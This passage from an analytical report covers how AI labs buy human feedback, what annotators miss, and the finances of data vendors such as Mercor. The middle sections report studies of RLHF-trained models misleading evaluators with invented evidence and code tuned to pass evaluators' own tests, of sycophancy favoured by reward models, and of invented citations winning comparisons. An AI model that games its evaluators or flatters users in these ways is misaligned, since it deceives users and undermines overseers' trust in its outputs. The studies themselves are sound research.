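| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

In one example, a user asks how much "120000 for 30 year" will come to in savings but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that invents a rate of 3% and penalises one that asks. Generating up to 32 rubrics per prompt did not help, presumably because each one omitted the same requirement.

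The gap of 22 to 28 points exaggerates the difference on ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning contained hidden errors, which is why some judges did worse than a coin toss. They also measured how accurately judges chose between responses, whereas Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect of training, where a rubric that is right on average may be good enough. But a model under training learns to produce whatever its rubric fails to penalise, so late in a long run its responses may look more like the pairs in RubricBench than like those in a random sample. Handshake's method was tested on the same pairs seven months later and got 59.8% right, excluding pairs its rubrics scored almost equally.

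Several groups have had models write drafts for people to correct. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 111 physicians GPT-5.1's draft rubrics for 7,034 medical comparisons. One physician proposed changes and another had to approve them, and three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173 at $24 an hour, or about five minutes and $2.16 per rubric. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have advertised for attorneys, each rubric would have cost about $36.

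Training a small model on rubrics that GPT-5.1 drafted and physicians corrected raised its score on the harder part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, a gain that reflects both the drafting and the corrections. Such corrections may make rubrics stricter, as human revision generally did in *RUBAS* (2026), which covers safety rules for AI agents. On average, though, scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics in that paper differed from scores from the human-revised ones by about 0.11, roughly as much as they differed from one another when GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times.

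Experts' work on one batch can also be reused for the next. Lyu and colleagues worked with the physicians to condense the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, such as when to send a patient to emergency care. GPT-5.1 then used these principles to write rubrics for 16,872 new questions, which physicians did not review individually. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models write more human-like rubrics when they see existing ones for similar questions. Vendors that sell rubrics may therefore be reducing future demand for them.

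Almost all of the training results above come from HealthBench. Medicine has an unusually large published literature for a model to draw on, so the results may not apply to something like a law firm's unwritten standards for a contract.

### Free labels from users

Chatbot companies can also collect feedback from hundreds of millions of users without paying them. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they meant by a question and may know more about the subject than an annotator would, but they have no reason to choose carefully. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that the usual checks don't work here, because the company can't insert gold items or repeated questions into a user's private conversation.

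One proposal is to generate the two responses with different models, one better than the other. Careful users should choose the better model's response more often than careless users do. Each user attends to a fraction η of the comparisons and guesses on the rest, as in the theory for paid annotators. If fully attentive users would prefer the better model's response in a share μ of comparisons, a user picks it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½).

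If μ, the probability that an attentive user picks the better model, is 0.7, such a user picks it 14 times in 20 on average, and a guesser picks it 10 times. Each count typically varies by about two by chance, so the company needs a long history of choices to tell the two users apart. It also needs to know μ, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6 or mostly guessing if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons. With 50 labels, the estimate would typically be off by six or seven percentage points.

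The method can identify users who click at random, but not those who choose carefully and are wrong. Lyu and colleagues had three physicians judge each pair of medical responses. All three agreed on 55% of pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians agreed with the original labels, which mostly reflected ordinary users' choices, only 60–64% of the time. User feedback is therefore a reasonable substitute for annotators when judging tone or convenience, but a poor one when judging whether medical advice is sound.

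### Will labs need fewer annotators?

There is a strong case that the need for bought labels will shrink. AI feedback matched human feedback on summaries and helpful dialogue in 2023, and the models that give it have since become much better. Xu and colleagues needed people for only 6–7% of comparisons, and Liu and colleagues sorted through tens of millions without human help. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the lab doesn't need a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that human labour costs about the same each year while models get better and cheaper. The textbook nevertheless expects large training operations to add human data eventually.

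The opposing view is that once a model can judge a kind of task reliably, labs have little reason to buy labels for it and move on to harder tasks that the model still gets wrong. A model that overlooks a missing interest rate when answering a question may well overlook it when writing the rubric. Results on difficult items support this view. Language models alone added almost nothing to Skywork's first round, and GPT-4o's labels failed on dialogue. In RubricBench, judges using their own rubrics scored 46.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 60.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. Human rubrics added 27 points for GPT-4o-mini and still added 22 for Gemini 3 Pro.

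Both sides can accept that people will label a smaller share of the data and that the remaining work will be harder. They disagree about whether new tasks will appear faster than models learn to judge them. None of these experiments measured that, because each used a fixed set of tasks. Over time, a fixed set favours the view that models will keep up, because newer models get better at judging the same tasks. A set chosen for its difficulty, like RubricBench, favours the opposite view. A fairer test would have each new generation of models judge the tasks that labs had just begun to train on, and have experts judge the same items. Spending on vendors is a rougher measure of demand for human feedback, since it also depends on prices and the number of competing labs.

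Even a lab that trained entirely on AI feedback would need some human judgment to check that feedback. Lee and colleagues relied on human evaluators to show that AI labels were good enough, and the HealthBench experiments used criteria that physicians wrote. For a new kind of task, a lab would have to collect human evidence of this kind again before trusting a model to do the labeling.

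## Experiments on what human raters fail to notice

People can check AI feedback only for errors they notice. Even honest, attentive annotators overlook some errors more often than others, and a model in training can learn to make the kind they miss. Inattentive guessing is less dangerous in this respect because it weakens a preference in the labels without reversing it.

### Errors in confident prose

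In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked workers on Prolific to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The workers were native English speakers with perfect approval records. One group scored each response from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. Another group marked specific faults, including false statements, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers in the second group earned £0.60 for each pair of responses. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

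The researchers varied the tone by giving the model a hidden instruction to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. They then checked a sample of responses themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error.

| Tone | Annotators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported more than half as many errors as the researchers found in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each style, so the 24.6% represents about 14 errors, and they concede that their own judgments are not strictly unbiased. Chance is still unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

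As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues planted responses that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators correctly scored them lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked them as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be true. A bad first impression apparently influenced their other judgments, and ordinary quality control would not have caught this.

Factual errors also had much less effect on overall scores than refusals did. Assertive responses tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, though good responses may simply sound more assured. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

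### Agreement with the user

Annotators may also favour a response because it agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which response the annotators had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

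No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had among the largest effects, but truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions. For each, they had a model make 4,096 attempts at a deceptive paragraph supporting it, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, then compared this paragraph with one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful one, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the deceptive paragraph to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it still preferred the deceptive paragraph for 45%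 of the hardest misconceptions.

The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so this experiment tested their resistance to persuasive writing more than to flattery. Some of the "misconceptions" are also arguable, such as the claim, in the hardest group, that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss.

Two papers from November 2026 suggest that preference labels are only partly responsible for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Most of it was present after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training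 often added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, but they argued that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

### How a missed error enters a model

The process starts with limited time. An annotator can't verify every claim in a long response, so they rely on cues that usually accompany good work, such as confidence, detail and citations. Suppose one response to the ibuprofen question correctly warns about the interaction in plain words. Another says the combination is safe and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. Let d be the probability that an annotator discovers the invention and rejects that response. If they miss it, they choose the response with the citation with probability q. Then

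P(false response wins) = (1 − d) · q

With invented values of d = 0.25 and q = 0.8, the false response wins 60% of the time. Collecting more labels would not change this, and taking a majority vote would make the false response win more often. If q stays at 0.8, the correct response wins more than half the time only when d exceeds 0.375.

The reward model learns from these verdicts that a confident citation raises the score. It can't distinguish real guidelines from invented ones unless it already has that information or can look it up. RLHF rewards both truth and confidence on easy questions, where they go together, but on hard questions the language model can invent a citation more easily than it can find the answer. As it does this more often, confidence becomes a less reliable sign of quality than it was in the responses annotators originally saw.

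### Approval before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the outputs before and after RLHF.

For the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

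The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
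|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training than before, so they had not become lazier.

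The outputs had changed in ways that the evaluators' usual checks missed. Invented evidence became more relevant and convincing, and arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first. One incorrect program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

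Serious flaws in the training weaken this result as evidence for the mechanism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The language model received only the beginning of each passage, which GPT-4o judged too short to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The training also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

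When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1 model, and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the short passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human evaluations. One of the original researchers defended the missing passages, saying that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

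Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained to sound right can fool people trying hard to catch it, but their experiment is weak evidence that a competently run RLHF project would produce one. None of its three rewards came from a vendor's annotators working on a lab's usual tasks, either.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval has misled people in released products, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than annotators. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

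### Remedies a vendor can sell

Much of what vendors offer, such as more time for annotators or people who know the subject, is a way to raise d, the chance of catching an error. These measures can fall well short. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT to review code containing deliberate bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The paper attributes this mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, so general programming experience was evidently not enough for some of the tasks.

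Raters seem to improve with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), workers on Prolific judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool of workers had more experience. This favours keeping a stable team over recruiting a new crowd for each batch. Combining several judgments also raised first-round accuracy to 80.6%, though voting can't correct an error that most people miss.

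Looking up sources doesn't always help raters notice errors. Hosking's annotators already had instructions to do so. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. People who knew they could earn an extra £6 for questioning the model well did no better than those who didn't know about the bonus.

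Long tasks by AI agents are also hard to rate because the final output may not reveal what the agent did. For *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read text from 29 pairs of AI sessions and judged whether the system had followed its instructions about how to work. They barely agreed (kappa 0.13), and the majority recognised none of the 15 cases of genuine compliance. The study was small and the task deliberately hard, but the results suggest that annotators need to see records of the agent's actions as well as its report.

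Experts with a rubric can be more consistent. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three researchers with PhD-level training graded 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science. Their average kappa was 0.67, which measures only how much they agreed with each other.

### Giving annotators an AI critic

A vendor or lab can also show annotators a model's criticism of each response. In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write such criticism. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described them, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train the model to write critiques that contractors ranked highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working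 alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

The critic was also run on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" responses. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only flagged responses. Contractors may also be too ready to accept a critique they are shown.

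Later studies confirm this danger. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, then gave people the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which it was least confident. Unaided individuals judged these sentences correctly 69.3% of the time. Showing them the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

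The best combination reached 91.3% on the whole set by letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and leaving the rest to a majority vote of people who were shown quotations. But in the later round, the quotations no longer helped the more practised workers, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A vendor that sells assisted annotation would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps its own staff.

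AI assistance can also improve a vendor's agreement figures without improving its labels. In a tiny trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four reviewers the same AI critique of a research paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. *EduPanel* (2026) tests over-reliance more directly. It hides deliberate errors among the AI scores shown to 12 experts rating teaching videos, and compares their ratings with ones they gave earlier without AI. Vendors could plant false critiques the way they plant gold items.

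Neither Jain and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues trained a model on the improved labels to see whether it became more truthful. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones, which may harm the trained model.

### Remedies that need different training

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. Simple versions require changing only the annotators' interface, but their results have been weak. Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing AI arguments and found no benefit.

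Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants were right 71% of the time after consulting a model that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped them when the model was wrong, but not significantly overall. The two sides did not answer each other over several rounds in either study, so these results provide little evidence about a full debate.

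A lab can also train the models themselves through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit when training uses AI feedback, so it is unclear whether human judges would gain as much. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating a response's later consequences, so that feedback depends less on how good the response looked at first. Both methods require the lab to change its training process, regardless of which labels it buys.

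Some changes to the reward are much simpler. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. The reward model then picked less sycophantic responses, and no new labels were needed. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and the full set of software tests. These models became more correct, and they misled evaluators far less often than models trained on the flawed rewards. Vendors can sell answer keys and tests, but only for tasks where someone can establish the right answer.

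If *Don't Blame The Preferences* is right about where most sycophancy comes from, labs also need to examine the much larger body of text they use for supervised fine-tuning. In all three model families, the four most sycophantic datasets were fine-tuning datasets. Paying only for more careful comparisons would not change those datasets.

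## Financial records: prices, margins and customers

Vendors are private companies and don't have to publish accounts. Most published figures on their finances come from investor documents, funding announcements and executives' posts, all of which are meant to make a company look like a good investment. Mercor's finances have the most complete public record.

### Mercor's accounts

Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to financial documents seen by The Information, a technology news site. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about $360 million. A Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), misreports the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025, which would greatly understate Mercor's growth.

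According to the same summary, Mercor's main cost is its contractors (its term for annotators), who receive about two-thirds of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

| First half of 2026 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Paid by model developers | $559 million |
| Paid by other customers | $55 million |
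| Passed on to contractors | $409 million |
| Left for Mercor | $205 million |

The last figure may be a little high, because the margin was probably lower in the first quarter. It is roughly twice the $97 million or so that Mercor kept in all of 2025, and it covers half the time. Mercor must pay its staff and other running costs out of this money. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

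Mercor's share of what customers pay has changed little since the company began. Its first customer paid $500 a week for an engineer, who received about 70% of that, according to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026).

The November funding round valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. Investors put in $750 million, but some of this went to employees who sold their shares. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, notes that Mercor has not disclosed how much went to the company or named a lead investor. Nvidia, one of the investors, is also an important customer.

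### Dependence on a few buyers

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The 91% figure covers all of them, so it does not show how much Mercor would lose if its largest customer left.

周 argues that Mercor has bargaining power over the labs because they compete on training data and need what it sells. But the labs have bargaining power too, since they can buy from Mercor's rivals and end projects at short notice. One project involving Meta's short videos, whose chat group had more than 5,000 people at one point, stopped suddenly in November 2025. Mercor's revenue kept growing in 2026 even after Meta paused its work with the company over a data breach, so Mercor could evidently withstand losing one large customer while others were buying more. It would have more difficulty withstanding a general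 cut in labs' spending.

Mercor has told prospective investors that it will depend less on labs. It forecasts gross revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with 57% from large companies in other industries and less than a third from labs. The forecast still assumes that labs will spend far more with Mercor than they do now. A 30% share would be about $21 billion a year, more than 18 times their rate of spending in the first half of 2026.

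The forecast also shows gross margin rising to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. To reach those margins, Mercor would have to charge more per hour of work, pay contractors less, or sell more products that it can reuse.

Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 for an undisclosed price. A vendor must pay for each new hour of annotation, but it can sell one of Deeptune's simulated business programs to several labs at little extra cost.

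Foody had personally invested in Deeptune about three months earlier, when it raised $43 million. He told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that a possible acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation". Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, sees a possible conflict of interest. Foody gained from a high price as a Deeptune shareholder, but should have wanted a low one as Mercor's chief executive. Because he also owns part of Mercor, a small stake in Deeptune would have given him little reason to overpay, but the size of that stake is not public.

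### Checking the daily payments

Mercor says on its web page *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* that it pays experts more than $4 million a day. News reports often cite 30,000 active contractors. At $4 million a day, payments would total $1.46 billion a year and average about $133 per contractor per day.

In June, Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Mercor took in about $167 million that month. Paying out $4 million a day would come to $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of annualized revenue. The financial documents put payments at two-thirds of revenue, which would be about $3.65 million a day. The $4 million claim is therefore plausible for a busy period, though it would leave a smaller margin than the 33% Mercor reported for the second quarter.

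It is not a good guide to the whole half-year, because two-thirds of $614 million over 181 days is about $2.3 million a day. In May, Mercor gave a still lower figure of more than $14 million a week, or $2 million a day, which may have been out of date.

The $133 average is less reliable because the reported number of contractors has hardly changed while payments have risen. In late 2025, Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises $350M at $10B valuation* reported the same 30,000 contractors but payments of $1.5 million a day, or $50 per contractor. Average earnings could have risen by a factor of 2.7 since then, but more likely the number of contractors grew too. At the average pay of $85 an hour that Data Phoenix reports, $133 a day corresponds to about 11 hours of work a week.

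Mercor's workforce is smaller than its network of five million experts. The $4 million in daily pay would come to 80 cents each if it were split among all of them.

A run rate can also make a fast-growing company's revenue to date look larger than it is. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, estimates a run rate of $760 million at the end of 2025. If the run rate had grown at a steady monthly rate to $2 billion in June, Mercor would have taken in about $695 million over the half-year, but it took in $614 million. Either most of the growth came late in the period or June was unusually good. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $3 billion by the end of October.

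### How gross revenue flatters a vendor

In a hypothetical example, two vendors each supply a lab with 1,000 hours of a lawyer's time, paying the lawyer $100 an hour and charging the lab $150. Each keeps $50,000, but one reports revenue of $150,000 because it counts everything the lab pays, while the other reports $50,000 because it counts only its fee.

Either figure can be legitimate. Under American accounting rules, a company counts the whole payment as revenue if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its fee if it arranges for someone else to provide the service. A vendor that manages a project and delivers finished data has a good case for counting the whole payment. But investors may then compare it with a software company, which typically keeps a far larger share of its revenue.

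Mercor's $20 billion valuation is ten times its June revenue run rate. If Mercor keeps a third of that revenue, the valuation is 30 times what it keeps. A software company also valued at ten times revenue, but keeping 80% of it, would be valued at 12.5 times what it kept.

Gross revenue can also grow when the vendor earns nothing extra. Suppose the lawyer's rate rises to $200 an hour and the vendor still adds $50. Gross revenue rises from $150,000 to $250,000, but the vendor keeps the same $50,000, so its margin falls from 33% to 20%. As labs move from generalists to doctors and lawyers, some of the growth in vendors' revenue may reflect higher pay for contractors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mercor instead charges a flat percentage, in which case its own earnings rise with the contractor's rate.

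### How the other vendors compare

Handshake's figures are the easiest to compare with Mercor's. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its gross annualized revenue from AI training had risen to nearly $1 billion in 2026, from $550 million in January. The higher figure is about half of Mercor's June run rate.

Snorkel AI sold software for building datasets until 2025, when it switched to selling datasets. It now relies on tens of thousands of experts to write tasks. Its chief executive announced a run rate of $375 million in September 2026, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

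The latest full-year revenue figure for Surge AI is for 2024. According to 虎嗅网, *Forbes* put it at about $1.2 billion, and Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told the magazine in 2025 that the company had been profitable almost from the start. Surge's 2024 revenue was more than three times what Mercor took in during 2025. Bloomberg reported 2024 revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI. Turing, which began by finding remote software engineers for companies, announced a run rate of about $300 million in early 2025. The recruiting startup micro1 told TechCrunch in December 2025 that it had passed $100 million.

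| Vendor | Revenue | Type of figure | Counts contractor pay? | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion, June 2026 | Run rate | Yes | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion, 2024 | Full year | Not stated | – |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion, 2026 | Run rate, AI training only | Yes | – |
| Scale AI | About $870 million, 2024 | Full year | Not stated | Over $29 billion, 2025 |
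| Snorkel AI | $375 million, September 2026 | Run rate | Not stated | $3.5 billion, September 2026 |
| Turing | About $300 million, early 2025 | Run rate | Not stated | $2.2 billion, March 2025 |
| micro1 | Over $100 million, December 2025 | Run rate | Not stated | $500 million, September 2025 |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the vendors. Some are nearly two years old, and Mercor and Handshake have multiplied their sales within months. Surge sells finished data, so it probably counts everything its customers pay as revenue. Scale's valuation is based on the price Meta paid for a 49% stake, which may have reflected more than the value of Scale's labeling business.

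### What labs pay for a unit of work

Prices are hard to compare because some sources report what an annotator earns and others what the customer pays. If Mercor pays two-thirds of its revenue to annotators, a customer pays about $1.50 for every dollar an annotator receives.

| Unit | Amount | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | $1 to over $10 | Vendor or annotator |
| Hour, general work on a large project | $16–21 | Annotator |
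| Hour, lawyer with Chinese experience | $70–80 | Annotator |
| Hour, average on Mercor | $85–95 | Annotator |
| Hour, radiologist | Up to $375 | Annotator |
| Recorded user activity, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–440) | Data seller |
| Complete record of a work task, China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,480) | Data seller |
| RL task with a grader | Mostly $200–2,000 | Vendor |
| Simulated copy of a website | About $20,000 | Vendor |

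The higher average for Mercor and the radiologist's rate come from a *Financial Times* profile, as summarised in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Contractors who spoke to *Forbes* gave the range for general work. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the prices for RL tasks, and said that $20,000 for a single task was possible but rare. The website estimate is from Kourabi and Patel.

Most RL tasks therefore cost less than the roughly $2,400 of computing that a lab uses to train on each one.

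### What makes one label dearer than another

For work that annotators produce item by item, a rough formula is

price = w · t · k · (1 + v) / [a · (1 − m)]

Here w is the annotator's hourly pay, t the hours spent on an item, k the number of people who label it, v the cost of review as a fraction of the labeling cost, a the share of items that pass inspection, and m the vendor's gross margin.

Take the pharmacists comparing answers about ibuprofen, with invented numbers. At $60 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $5.

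1. Three pharmacists judge each pair, so the cost rises to $15.
2. Review adds 20%, which makes it $18.
3. One comparison in ten fails inspection and the vendor replaces it, so each accepted comparison costs $20.
4. The vendor keeps a third of the price, so the lab pays $30.

The lab therefore pays six times as much for each comparison as one pharmacist earns for judging it. An order of 10,000 comparisons would cost $300,000. Using a single annotator per comparison, as OpenAI usually did for InstructGPT, would reduce that to $100,000.

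Under this formula, an annotator with a lower hourly rate may cost more per accepted item if they work slowly, need more review or have half their items rejected. 虎嗅网 describes a similar calculation by Chinese vendors. They start from what an expert normally earns for comparable work and how long the job will take, then add the cost of organising the workflow, writing criteria, building the environment and checking for errors.

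Expertise can be scarce because few people have it or because their employers keep it private. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody explains that businesses don't want to give labs data that would help automate much of their work. Labs instead pay those businesses' former employees, who know how the work is done. A former banker can describe how analysts build a financial model, which the finished merger agreement doesn't show. Such descriptions may be valuable to a lab, but former employees might also pass on confidential information.

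Complex tasks take longer to make than comparisons of two chatbot answers, because someone has to build the materials first. For one set of software-repair tasks, Mercor's engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs for each task and added 10 to 20 lines showing signs of a fault. They also set up chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair.

Vendors charge more for exclusivity because they give up other sales. Founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much, perhaps because they had expected to sell each environment to four or five labs. Selling more to the same lab is harder because the lab can make variations of what it has already bought. 虎嗅网 reports that a developer can turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 this way, so a vendor that has covered one branch of law must move on to another.

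### The rise of Chinese vendors

Chinese labs began buying this kind of data on a large scale roughly six months to a year after American ones, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more from outside suppliers in 2026, and one vendor said DeepSeek had created a job specifically for buying data. Single orders worth millions or tens of millions of yuan have become common (10 million yuan is about $1.5 million).

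The best-known new vendor is UniPat. In September 2026, the company, then less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba expected to lead and Tencent taking part. Its founder, Li Kuan, previously worked on model training and training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. UniPat has built simulations of 23 business programs and a collection of 3,213 expert-written cases, with an average of about 22 grading criteria each.

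Humanlaya seeks the emails, chats and work records of bankrupt companies that employed about 100 people at their peak, so that it can reconstruct how their offices operated. These records contain the false starts and routine exchanges that experts might forget to include in an invented task. But they show what employees did without always explaining why, so a vendor still needs people to write the grading criteria. They may also contain personal information about people who never agreed to sell it.

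Investors seem to be paying for expected growth. Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that one Chinese vendor was valued at $1 billion on $30 million of orders, or 33 times its orders. Mercor's valuation in November was at most 10 times its June revenue run rate. Orders are also weaker evidence than revenue because they can fall through or take years to deliver.

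Demand varies among labs. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seldom buys data from outside, and MiniMax has only recently begun setting up a purchasing process. Labs have also begun to calculate the return on what they buy. The new vendors may also soon face an American competitor. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers.

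### The cost of paying everyone

Labs pay vendors for only a small part of the human work that goes into their models. Most of the text a model learns from comes from books, websites and computer code whose authors the lab usually did not pay.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. The models were released between 2016 and 2024. Even at deliberately low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

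A simplified calculation shows why the figure is so large. Suppose a model trains on 11 trillion words and a person writes 1,000 words an hour. Writing that text would take 11 billion hours and, at $5 an hour, cost $55 billion. Mercor, which pays its contractors $4 million a day, would take about 38 years to pay that much.

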